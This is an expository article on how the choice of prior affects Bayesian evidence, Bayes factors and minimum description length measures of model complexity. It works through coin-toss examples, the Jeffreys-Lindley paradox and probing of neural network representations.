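# Prior sensitivity in Bayesian measures of model complexity

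## What does it mean to measure a model's complexity with a prior?

People who compare statistical models usually want one that fits the data without being needlessly complex. Bayesian statistics and information theory each have a measure of this trade-off, and both measures depend on a prior. A prior is a probability distribution over models, or over a model's parameters, that the analyst chooses before using the data. Prior sensitivity is how much a conclusion changes when the prior changes but the data stay the same.

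This problem also affects research on neural networks. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) warned in *Pareto Probing* that researchers "can always 'hack' the prior to favor certain probes over others", even when the favoured probes are ones no one would intuitively consider simple. A researcher might report that a network stores some piece of grammar in a simple form, when another prior would have made the same form look complicated. The result would then reflect the choice of prior at least as much as the network.

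A representation is the vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes internally for an input. A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from those vectors, without changing the network. For example, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, took vectors from the language model ELMo for about 950,000 words of English text and trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and turns the result into probabilities over labels: $p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$. If a simple probe gets the labels right, this suggests that the vectors already hold the part of speech in an accessible form. If only an elaborate probe succeeds, the probe may have learned the task by itself. Telling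 these cases apart requires a measure of how simple a probe is, which a prior can provide.

### Evidence, and the two places where a prior enters

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions that share a form and differ only in the values of adjustable quantities called parameters. For example, "the coin is fair" is a model with no parameters, and "the coin has some unknown bias" is a model with one, the chance of heads $\theta$. The likelihood is the probability that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. If ten tosses produce a particular sequence with eight heads and two tails, the likelihood under the second model is $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$.

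The evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta .$$

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal likelihood, or evidence, as the probability of generating the dataset when one draws the parameters at random from the prior. The fair coin has no unknown parameter to average over, so its evidence is $(1/2)^{10} = 0.000977$. For the coin with unknown bias, a uniform prior spreads probability evenly over every $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and integrating the likelihood over this prior gives $8!\,2!/11! = 1/495$, or 0.00202. We can check this by counting, since a uniform prior makes all eleven possible counts of heads equally likely. Eight heads therefore has probability 1/11, and dividing that equally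 among its 45 possible orderings gives 1/495.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidences. Here it is about 2.07 in favour of the unknown bias, a mild preference. Had the sequence held five heads instead, the unknown-bias model's evidence would have been $1/2772$, or 0.000361, and the Bayes factor would have been 2.7 in favour of the fair coin. The unknown-bias model can fit a balanced sequence as well as the fair coin can, since $\theta = 0.5$ lies within its range, but it loses because it also spread probability over lopsided sequences that did not occur. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, made this central to the Bayesian account of simplicity, in which the preference for the simpler model comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior, without a separate penalty for complexity.

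Analysts can also add one by hand. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between two models after the data as

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} .$$

The weights $P(M_1)$ and $P(M_2)$ express how plausible each model was before seeing the data. Someone who thinks fair coins are nine times as common as biased ones would multiply the Bayes factor by those odds and still favour the fair coin after the eight heads, by a little over four to one. The distribution $p(\theta \mid M)$ over the parameters inside one model is a separate choice, and it is used to calculate the evidence. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) therefore distinguishes two Occam's razors. One operates through the weights on models, as when a geneticist decides in advance that an explanation involving 100 genes is more plausible than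 one involving 10,000, and the other operates through the evidence. A Bayes factor reported alone doesn't depend on the model weights, but it still depends on the parameter prior.

The parameter prior can strongly affect how models compare. MacKay considers two explanations of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11: a rule that adds a fixed integer each time, and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. He gives the two rules equal prior weight, lets the starting number and the added integer range from −50 to 50, and lets each coefficient of the cubic be any fraction with a numerator in that range and a denominator from 1 to 50. The odds favor the additive rule by about forty million to one. Since both rules fit the sequence perfectly, those odds come entirely from the parameter priors, and MacKay grants that the figure depends on subjective assumptions about them.

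In one common usage, every parameter setting counts as a separate model, so the prior over models is the same as the prior over parameters, and there is nothing to average over within a model. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, instead distinguishes a "point hypothesis", a single function such as $5x^2 + 4x + 3$, from a model, such as the set of all second-degree polynomials. Pimentel and colleagues follow the first usage for linear probes. They multiply the likelihood by a prior $p(W)$ over weight matrices and call $p(W)$ a prior over models. Their warning is therefore about the distribution over a probe's weights, though its wording might suggest a choice between kinds of probe.

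### How the evidence penalises complexity

The size of the penalty follows from Bayes' theorem applied inside a single model. After seeing the data, the analyst holds a posterior distribution over the parameters,

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)} ,$$

where the evidence $p(D)$ is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. Often the numerator has a single tall peak at some value $\hat\theta$. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width, so

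$$p(D) \approx p(D \mid \hat\theta) \times p(\hat\theta)\, \sigma_{\text{post}} ,$$

with $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ the width of the posterior. If the prior is uniform over a range of width $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$, its density is $1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}$ everywhere, and the evidence becomes the best-fit likelihood multiplied by

$$\text{Occam factor} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{post}}}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}} .$$

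MacKay interprets the Occam factor as the fraction of the model's parameter space that remains plausible given the data. This factor lowers the model's marginal likelihood when the data rule out parameter values that the prior allowed. If a parameter could have taken a hundred distinguishable values and only one remains, it lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of 100.

For the coin, the likelihood peaks at $\theta = 0.8$ with a value of 0.00671. A bell curve matched to that peak has an effective width of 0.317, and the prior has width 1, so the Occam factor is about 0.32. This means the ten tosses narrow the bias down to about a third of its range. Multiplying the peak likelihood by the Occam factor gives 0.00213, which is close to the exact evidence of 0.00202.

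A neural network is a much less friendly case for the approximation. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, point out that such peak-based estimates can perform poorly, probably more so with today's heavily over-parameterised models. They rearrange Bayes' theorem and get an exact version for nothing:

$$\log p(D) = \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \log \frac{p(\hat\theta \mid D)}{p(\hat\theta)} .$$

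The penalty is now the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density at the fitted value. It requires no assumption about the shape of the peak.

The same rearrangement holds at every $\theta$ the posterior allows, so one can also average it over the posterior, as Mattei does. This brings in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $q$ departs from another, $r$:

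$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{q(x)}{r(x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $r$ generally changes its value. The averaged identity is

$$\log_2 p(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[\log_2 p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big).$$

The log evidence is the expected log likelihood under the posterior, minus the KL divergence from prior to posterior. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Normal-Gamma Distribution*, a 2016 paper on computing this penalty for one family of distributions, interprets the divergence as surprise. A model is complex to the extent that accepting it after seeing the data means moving away from one's earlier assumptions. Under this interpretation, complexity depends on the prior as well as the model's equations, so two analysts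 with the same equations and data can assign different complexities if their priors differ.

In base-2 logarithms, the coin's evidence of 1/495 corresponds to 8.95 bits. Rougier and Priebe's formula divides this into 7.22 bits of misfit and 1.73 bits of complexity, while the KL identity divides it into 7.87 bits of misfit and 1.08 bits of complexity. Both decompositions are exact, so even under one fixed prior, the model's complexity depends on which decomposition is used.

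### Priors and codes are interchangeable

Measuring these quantities in bits connects them to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model. MDL seems to avoid priors because it is defined only in terms of message lengths.

It isn't one, because of a theorem about codes. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can always tell where one message ends and the next starts. Kraft's inequality states that a prefix code with whole-number lengths $L(x)$ exists if and only if

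$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1 .$$

The condition works like a budget. Grünwald's small example encodes the letters a, b and c as 0, 10 and 11. The lengths are 1, 2 and 2, and the sum is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$, which spends the whole budget. Nobody can shorten the codeword for c without lengthening another. The terms $2^{-L(x)}$ also behave exactly like probabilities, so every code implies a distribution (one that may sum to less than one). In the other direction, any distribution $P$ yields a code with lengths

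$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x) ,$$

rounded up to a whole bit. The rounding adds less than one bit to a message, and theorists normally ignore it. The fair coin's 0.000977 is thus the same statement as 10 bits, and the unknown bias's 0.00202 the same as 8.95. A Bayes factor of 2.07 is a saving of 1.05 bits.

When the correspondence is applied to models instead of data, every measure of simplicity defines a prior. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that any assignment of description lengths to predictors that satisfies Kraft's inequality induces a prior proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$. They also note that at most $2^k$ predictors can have a length of $k$ bits or less. An analyst therefore can't give every probe a short description, though any single favourite can have one.

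The theorem gives no reason to pick one code over another. Grünwald observes that the description of a fixed hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another, which puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) still lists this as a main problem with the simplest form of MDL, and in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) write of a "potentially arbitrary choice of prior" behind the code length of a neural network.

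### Two ways to pay for the parameters

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that Kraft's inequality ties a code to a single distribution, while a model with adjustable parameters is a family of distributions. The family alone does not determine a code, so the model needs one further decision before it has a code length.

The most direct remedy is the two-part code. The sender first transmits a parameter value, then the data encoded with the help of that value, and picks the value that makes the total shortest:

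$$L_{\text{two-part}}(D) = \min_{\theta}\big\{ -\log_2 \alpha(\theta) - \log_2 p(D \mid \theta) \big\} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prior over the parameter values that the sender can name. Minimising this sum gives the most probable parameter value after the data. Since no finite message can name an arbitrary real number, the sender must also choose a precision, which affects the total length. Suppose the sender can name the coin's bias only as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with equal probability on each. Naming 0.8 takes $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits and the tosses take another 7.22, for a total of 10.68, which is more than the fair coin's 10 bits. Averaging the likelihood over the same eleven values under the same prior gives 9.09 bits, which is fewer than the fair coin's 10. The two calculations use the same prior and data but favour different models, because the two-part code spends bits singling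 out one bias when its neighbours explain the tosses nearly as well.

For neural networks this excess becomes very large. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) consider a network with a million parameters, each stored in the standard 32 bits. The parameters alone take 32 million bits, about 200 times the number needed to send, without a model, all the labels of CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes.

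The variational code avoids paying for precision that the data do not support. The sender chooses a distribution $\beta$ over the parameters in place of a single value, and the length is

$$L_{\text{var}}(D) = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[\log_2 p(D \mid \theta)\big].$$

The justification is known as the bits-back argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a value of $\theta$ from $\beta$, transmits that value using a number of bits set by the prior $\alpha$, and then transmits the data. From the data, the receiver can work out $\beta$, and then use $\beta$ and $\theta$ to recover the random bits. Those bits could have carried another message, so they are subtracted from the total. On average, the remaining length is the KL divergence plus the number of bits used to send the data.

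This is the KL identity with its sign reversed and $\beta$ in place of the posterior. Blier and Ollivier note that the variational length is therefore never below $-\log_2 p(D)$, and equals it only when $\beta$ is the exact posterior. For the coin, a sender who leaves $\beta$ equal to the uniform prior uses no bits for the parameter and 14.4 bits for the tosses. Moving $\beta$ to the posterior uses 1.08 bits for the parameter but reduces the tosses to 7.87 bits, giving the minimum total of 8.95. With a neural network the exact posterior is intractable, so analysts search for an approximation within a convenient family of distributions. A long variational code may therefore mean that the model is complex under the prior, or only that the search found a poor approximation.

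Voita and Titov use this code for their part-of-speech probes, with a prior that encourages training to remove whole neurons from the probe. Under that prior, weights that leave few neurons active tend to take few bits to send. A prior concentrated around a particular dense weight matrix would instead let that matrix be sent in few bits, and the code would also satisfy Kraft's inequality.

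## How far can the choice of prior change which model is preferred?

By choosing the prior, an analyst can give a model any evidence between the likelihood of its worst-fitting parameter value and the likelihood of its best-fitting one. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022), in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, prove the two limits in a couple of lines. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the likelihood of the observed data at parameter value $\theta$, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ for its lowest and highest values. A prior integrates to one, so

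$$p(D \mid M) = \int \ell(\theta)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta \;\le\; \ell_{\max} \int p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta = \ell_{\max} .$$

The same step with $\ell_{\min}$ shows that the evidence can't fall below $\ell_{\min}$. A prior with probability $w$ on the best-fitting value and $1-w$ on the worst-fitting value gives evidence $w\,\ell_{\max} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\min}$, which takes every value from the lower limit $\ell_{\min}$ to the upper limit $\ell_{\max}$ as $w$ goes from 0 to 1.

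For the coin that gave eight heads and two tails, the likelihood is $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$ and the fair coin's evidence is 0.000977. Five priors over the unknown bias give these results:

| Prior on the chance of heads | Evidence | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.00671 | 6.9 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| Uniform from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.00604 | 6.2 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.00202 | 2.1 to 1 for the unknown bias |
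| Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | 0.000132 | 7.4 to 1 for the fair coin |
| All at 0.1 | 0.0000000081 | 120,000 to 1 for the fair coin |

Priors spread over a range of biases can also reverse the preference. Someone who suspects a bias towards heads of about 0.8 and someone who suspects a bias towards tails, but is unsure how large, get opposite answers of similar strength from the same ten tosses. No prior can favour the unknown-bias model by more than 6.9 to 1, but the odds against it have no upper limit. A prior concentrated on a coin that always lands heads gives the model an evidence of zero, because the sequence contains tails.

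*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) states the same result in terms of the Occam factor. This factor is defined as the evidence divided by $\ell_{\max}$, with no assumption about the shape of the peak, and it must lie between $\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}$ and 1. A value of 1 means there is no penalty for complexity. Every model in the table has the same equation and one adjustable parameter, but the penalty ranges from none to a factor of about 830,000.

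The upper end of the range is more worrying for anyone who wants to use evidence to guard against overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues imagine a prior concentrated on one badly overfitted solution. A model with this prior is "simple" in that it can generate almost nothing except the dataset at hand, so it has high evidence but predicts new data poorly. An analyst would normally need to see the data to find that prior.

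The ceiling still prevents some abuses of the prior. On the sequence of five heads and five tails, the unknown-bias model could at best have tied with the fair coin, whatever its prior. More generally, a model whose maximum likelihood is lower than a rival's evidence loses under every parameter prior. If an analyst concentrated each model's prior on its own best-fitting value, the Bayes factor would compare only best fits and would no longer penalize complexity.

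### Making any hypothesis the simplest for one bit

Description length allows the same manipulation, and it is easy to see what it costs. Take any code for a set of hypotheses that satisfies Kraft's inequality, with lengths $L(h)$, and pick a favourite $h^*$. Give the favourite the one-bit codeword 0, and put a 1 in front of every other hypothesis's old codeword. The new lengths are 1 for the favourite and $L(h)+1$ for the rest, and

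$$\frac12 + \sum_{h \ne h^*} 2^{-(L(h)+1)} \;=\; \frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{h \ne h^*} 2^{-L(h)} \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac12 = 1 .$$

So the new code is as legitimate as the old one. If codeword lengths are whole numbers and there is more than one hypothesis, every old codeword had at least one bit, so every hypothesis except the favourite now needs at least two. The favourite therefore has the shortest codeword, whichever hypothesis it is. In terms of priors, the analyst has put half the probability on $h^*$ and halved the probability of everything else.

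Giving one model a one-bit codeword can shorten its description by any amount, while lengthening the description of each other model by only one bit. A network with a million 32-bit weights can go from 32 million bits to a single bit. But the sender and receiver must agree in advance on a codebook that now contains those million weights, and the description length doesn't include the codebook.

In the earlier two-part code for the coin, naming any of the eleven bias values took 3.46 bits, and the fair coin was preferred because its total was 10 bits against 10.68 for the biased coin. If the analyst instead gives 0.8 a one-bit name, the biased coin's total falls to $1 + 7.22 = 8.22$ bits and it is preferred. If 0.1 gets the one-bit name, sending the tosses using that value takes another 26.9 bits. The sender does better to use 0.8, which now takes 4.46 bits to name, but the total is then 11.68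 bits, more than the fair coin's 10. Although 0.1 is now the simplest hypothesis in the code, nobody would choose it, because shortening its description doesn't improve its fit to the tosses.

When there are three or more hypotheses, only one can have a one-bit codeword, because two such codewords would reach the limit set by the Kraft inequality and leave none for a third hypothesis. An argument that a hypothesis is simple therefore needs a reason for giving that hypothesis the short codeword.

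### Why a vague prior is a strong choice

An analyst who wants to avoid favouritism may choose a vague prior, one spread over a very wide range of parameter values. This usually works well for estimating a parameter, but in model comparison it heavily penalises whichever model has the vague prior.

LaMont and Wiggins (2016), in *The Lindley paradox*, use an example from biophysics. An experimenter perturbs a tiny bead and measures its position several times to find out whether it moved. The null hypothesis puts the displacement $\mu$ at exactly zero. The alternative lets $\mu$ be anything, with a bell-curve prior centred on zero and a standard deviation, or width, of $\tau$. Let $s$ be the standard error, the typical error in the average of the measurements, and let $z$ be the measured displacement in standard errors. The Bayes factor in favour of the null is

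$$\mathrm{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1+k}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{1+k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{s^2} .$$

Widening the prior can reverse which model is preferred while barely changing the estimate. Suppose the bead appears to have moved by three standard errors. If the prior is 10 times as wide as the standard error, the odds are 8.6 to 1 that the bead moved. If the prior is 1,000 times as wide, the odds are 11 to 1 that it did not. An experimenter who assumes the bead moved and only wants to estimate how far gets 2.97 standard errors with the narrower prior and 3.00 with the wider one, with almost identical uncertainty.

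The reason lies in what cancels. A flat prior multiplies the likelihood by the same constant at every parameter value, and normalising the posterior removes the constant. The evidence keeps it. For a uniform prior over a region of volume $|B|$, Llorente and colleagues write

$$p(D \mid M) = \frac{1}{|B|} \int_B \ell(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

With a uniform prior on a region $B$, the evidence is the integral of the likelihood over $B$ divided by the volume $|B|$. Once $B$ covers all the values that fit the data reasonably well, enlarging it adds almost nothing to the integral but still increases $|B|$, so the evidence falls. If the likelihood has a finite integral over the whole parameter space, the evidence goes to zero as $|B|$ grows without limit. A good model can therefore have low evidence just because its prior is spread out.

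LaMont and Wiggins express this as a threshold for wide priors. The Bayes factor favours movement only if the measured displacement exceeds about $\sqrt{2\ln(\tau/s)}$ standard errors. This threshold is 2.1 when the prior width $\tau$ is 10 times the standard error $s$, 3.7 when it is 1,000 times and 5.3 when it is a million times. The threshold rises slowly but without limit, so with an infinitely wide prior no finite displacement would count as movement.

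Statisticians have known about this since the 1930s. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it through the work of Harold Jeffreys, who developed most of the early Bayes factor tests. In 1939 he gave the approximate Bayes factor for the null as

$$K = \frac{m}{s} \cdot \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

Here $m$ is the length of the range over which the alternative's prior is uniform, $s$ is the standard error and $z$ is again the estimate in standard errors. Doubling $m$ doubles the support for the null. Jeffreys explained this by comparing how much of a coincidence the estimate would be under each hypothesis, and wrote that "we adopt the less remarkable coincidence." If the parameter could equally well lie anywhere in a range of length $m$, the chance that it falls within one standard error of zero is $2s/m$. With a range of 1,000 standard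 errors that is one in 500, so an estimate close to zero would be a remarkable coincidence under the alternative but is expected under the null. An estimate far from zero would be very unlikely under the null, but no more unlikely than any other under the alternative.

Dennis Lindley made the problem famous in 1957 by comparing the Bayesian result with that of the standard significance test. That test rejects the null when data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the null were true, which here means an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) calculates how far the two approaches can diverge. The example has 16,818 observations, a prior as wide as the spread of a single observation, equal prior odds, and an estimate exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero. The null is then at the edge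 of rejection under the significance test, but the Bayesian calculation gives it a probability of 95 percent.

Robert then reinterprets the same formula. It depends on the prior width and the standard error only through their ratio, so a single observation with a prior about 130 times as wide as the measurement error gives the same answer. He finds the result "not paradoxical in the least" when it is read this way. As the prior widens, the probability it gives to any set of values compatible with the data shrinks towards zero. If someone specifies nothing about the alternative, the data provide no reason to prefer it to a hypothesis that names a definite value.

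Lindley's equations also mistakenly left out the length of the interval over which the alternative's prior was uniform, as Maurice Bartlett pointed out within months. According to Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Bartlett noted that restoring the length makes the probability of the null "much more arbitrary", since somebody has to choose that length. Bartlett added that a uniform prior over the whole real line gives the null infinite support, which he called a "silly answer". *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) concludes that with the correction in place, "two Bayesians could strongly disagree with each other", a consequence that Lindley's original version had hidden.

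Wagenmakers and Ly found the infinite case in Jeffreys's first paper on these tests, from 1935, though textbooks often credit Bartlett with discovering it. Jeffreys wrote that if nothing limits the range of possible values, "we shall never be able to infer a systematic difference" however many observations we have. His remedy was to treat testing separately from estimation. A uniform prior works for estimating a parameter but is wrong for testing whether the parameter is zero, because the mere suggestion that it might be zero already carries some presumption that it is small. He did not think the exact range mattered much in practice. The range affects the threshold only through its logarithm, so an error of a factor of two will seldom change the result of the test.

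Particle physicists conventionally announce a discovery at five standard errors. Cousins calculates how much less likely the data are under the null than under the best-fitting alternative: 0.14 at two standard errors, 0.011 at three, 0.00034 at four and 0.0000037 at five. The Occam factor has to be smaller than the corresponding number to reverse the preference. At five standard errors, the prior would need to be roughly 270,000 times as wide as the measurement error. Cousins gives examples from particle physics in which the ratio of prior width to measurement error is large enough to reverse results of up to at least four standard errors. He suggests that this surprises people because teachers often introduce the Bayes factor as the number by which the data change the prior odds, which gives the impression that everything subjective is in the odds.

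### Improper priors leave the Bayes factor undefined

A vague prior of finite width gives a definite Bayes factor, though perhaps not a desirable one. Statisticians usually express complete ignorance formally with an improper prior, a function whose total area is infinite, such as one equal to 1 everywhere on the real line. It isn't a probability distribution, because no constant can scale that area to one.

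In estimation this does no harm as long as the likelihood times the prior has a finite area. Write the improper prior as $c\,h(\theta)$, with $c$ an arbitrary positive number. The constant appears above and below the line in Bayes' theorem and drops out of the posterior. In a Bayes factor each model brings its own constant:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{c_1}{c_2} \cdot \frac{\int \ell_1(\theta)\, h_1(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int \ell_2(\theta)\, h_2(\theta)\, d\theta} .$$

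Neither the data nor the models determine $c_1/c_2$, so the analyst can choose it to make the Bayes factor favour either model by any margin. A change of units can also shift the Bayes factor by accident. Suppose the experimenter tests whether the bead moved, using a prior density of 1 everywhere, and records the displacement first in millimetres and then in micrometres. For the same displacement, the second calculation gives a Bayes factor a thousand times more favourable to movement, because a density of 1 per micrometre is a density of 1,000 per millimetre.

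Llorente and colleagues describe a case where the difficulty seems to go away. If both models contain the same parameter, such as an instrument's noise level, and the analyst gives it the same improper prior in each, the constants cancel. Robert (2015), in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, doubts that parameters in different models are ever "the same" in the required sense. For example, one regression might predict an outcome from one variable, and another might add a second variable. Both have a coefficient for the first variable and a noise level, and both may use the same symbols for them. But one expects the coefficient to shrink and the noise to fall when the second variable is added, so the shared symbols stand for different quantities.

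One might hope to rescue an infinitely wide prior by lowering the null's prior probability as the alternative's prior widens, so that the two effects balance. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that this fails however one does it. For a single observation with a standard error of 1, let $\rho$ be the prior probability of the null and $\sigma$ the width of the alternative's prior. Everything depends on

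$$m(\sigma) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

as $\sigma$ grows. If $m$ goes to zero, the null ends up with probability 1 whatever the data. If $m$ grows without limit, the null ends up with probability 0 whatever the data. Balancing the two so that $m$ settles at a positive constant means sending $\rho$ to zero, and then a hypothesis that started with probability zero finishes with a positive one, which Bayes' theorem does not allow. Villa and Walker conclude that the width has to be finite, and so someone has to choose it.

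### A reversal between two ordinary priors

Infinite widths and priors concentrated on a point are easy to dismiss as unrealistic. Robert suggested examining how the prior's scale affects the Bayes factor in ordinary use, and *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* (Lovric, 2025) does so. It tests whether $n$ observations with a known standard deviation of 1 have a true mean of zero. The alternative has a normal prior of width $\tau$ centred on zero. This is the same as the earlier bead problem, with $k = n\tau^2$.

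Lovric's theorem concerns what happens to the Bayes factor when the data stay fixed and the prior widens. The logarithm of the earlier formula has the derivative

$$\frac{d \ln \mathrm{BF}_{01}}{dk} = \frac{1 + k - z^2}{2(1+k)^2} .$$

At $k=0$ the alternative's prior has no width, the two hypotheses coincide and the Bayes factor is 1. If the estimate lies more than one standard error from zero, the derivative starts out negative, so widening the prior at first helps the alternative. The Bayes factor reaches its minimum at $k = z^2 - 1$. After that it rises for good, and since $\sqrt{1+k}$ has no upper limit it must cross 1 again exactly once. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the crossing, which Lovric calls the flip point:

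$$(1+k^*)\ln(1+k^*) = z^2 k^* .$$

Priors narrower than the flip point favour an effect, and wider ones favour the null. Every result significant at the usual 5 percent level has $|z| > 1.96$, so it has a flip point.

His main example has 50 observations and $z = 2$, which corresponds to an average of 0.28. The equation gives $k^* = 49.44$, or a width of 0.99. A width of 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, which favours an effect, while a width of 1.5 gives 1.47, which favours no effect. Neither width looks unusual. The preference also reverses under a Cauchy prior, which has heavier tails, so the normal prior's thin tails are not the cause. The Cauchy Bayes factor is about 0.9 at a scale of 0.6 and about 1.3 at a scale of 1. At 0.707, the default scale in widely used software, it is almost exactly 1.

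The two analysts in Lovric's example get Bayes factors on opposite sides of 1, but neither has learned much. Starting from even odds, the first would give the null a probability of 45 percent and the second 59 percent. Lovric describes a Bayes factor of 0.62, from another example, as weak evidence, and the first analyst's 0.83 is weaker. He correctly argues that 0.5 and 2.0 are evidence for opposite hypotheses, not two strengths of evidence for the same one. But the change of direction in his example would make a large difference only if analysts claimed an effect whenever the Bayes factor was below 1.

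Substituting the location of the minimum, $k = z^2 - 1$, gives the lowest possible Bayes factor for this family of priors, $|z|\,e^{-(z^2-1)/2}$. At $z=2$ that is 0.446, so the best odds any prior in the family can give for an effect are 2.24 to 1, at a width of 0.245. A prior concentrated on the observed average would reach the general ceiling of 7.4 to 1. Requiring a bell curve centred on zero thus removes most of the scope for exaggerating an effect. Support for the null has no such limit, because widening the prior enough can make it arbitrarily large. A width of 100, for example, gives 96 to 1 against the effect from the same data.

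Combining Lovric's flip points with these two ceilings shows what happens as the data get stronger:

| Estimate, in standard errors | Width at which the verdict flips (50 observations) | Best odds for an effect, bell curve centred on zero | Best odds for an effect, any prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.2 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.99 | 2.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 3.20 | 5.5 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
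| 3.0 | 12.72 | 18 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

When the estimate is three standard errors from the null value, the Bayes factor favors the null only if the prior treats effects of a dozen standard deviations as routine, and odds of 10 to 1 for the null require a prior width of about 127 standard deviations. Few analysts would accept priors this wide. With ordinary priors, then, the choice of prior changes which model is preferred mainly when the data are close to indecisive. This is less reassuring when measurements are precise, because the result depends on the prior's width relative to the standard error. In Lovric's example, with 5,000 observations and $z=1.96$, the preference switches to the null at a width of 0.09, and increasing the width from 0.05 to 2 raises the Bayes factor for the null from 0.62 to 20.7.

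Prior sensitivity also depends on the question being tested. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* reports that tests of a null hypothesis depend on the prior's scale, while tests of "informative" hypotheses, such as a prediction about the direction of an effect, do not. In Lovric's example, when the question is whether the true mean is positive or negative rather than whether it is zero, the two analysts get odds of about 40 to 1 and 42 to 1 that it is positive. Widening the prior dilutes both of these hypotheses equally, but in a test against exactly zero it dilutes only the alternative.

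### Is the sensitivity a defect?

Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics. They disagree about whether a measure of evidence ought to behave like this.

Robert thinks analysts rarely have good grounds for choosing the prior's scale, which can affect which model is preferred. Jeffreys recommended a Cauchy prior for testing the size of an effect, and Robert observes that the argument for it requires heavy tails but leaves the scale open, with "no particular reason to be set to 1". He would replace the Bayes factor with a mixture model, in which each observation comes from the first model with probability $\alpha$ and from the second with probability $1-\alpha$, and the analyst estimates $\alpha$. This removes the need for prior weights on the models and permits some improper priors. The analyst still needs a prior for $\alpha$, and the estimate measures how far the data resemble each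 model, whereas the Bayes factor compares how well each model predicted all the data.

Lotfi and colleagues count the statistician Andrew Gelman among the critics. Gelman dislikes calculations that end with a result such as a 60 percent probability that some coefficient is exactly zero. He would keep the coefficient in the model and let the data shrink it towards zero, which turns the test into an estimation problem, where vague priors do little harm. MacKay replied that they agreed more than it seemed. He also wanted large models that the analyst believes in, and did not favour simple ones for their own sake. He argued that honest averaging penalises needless flexibility whether or not the analyst intends it to. On that view, the penalty is only as good as the belief behind the prior, and the argument does not cover a prior width chosen for convenience.

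In *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010), Vanpaemel calls sensitivity to the prior an attractive feature. The parameters in a mathematical model of memory or attention represent psychological quantities, and a theory usually has implications for their values. The prior expresses which values are possible under the theory and which are likely. It is therefore as much a part of the model as the equation, and a measure that ignored it would leave out part of the theory.

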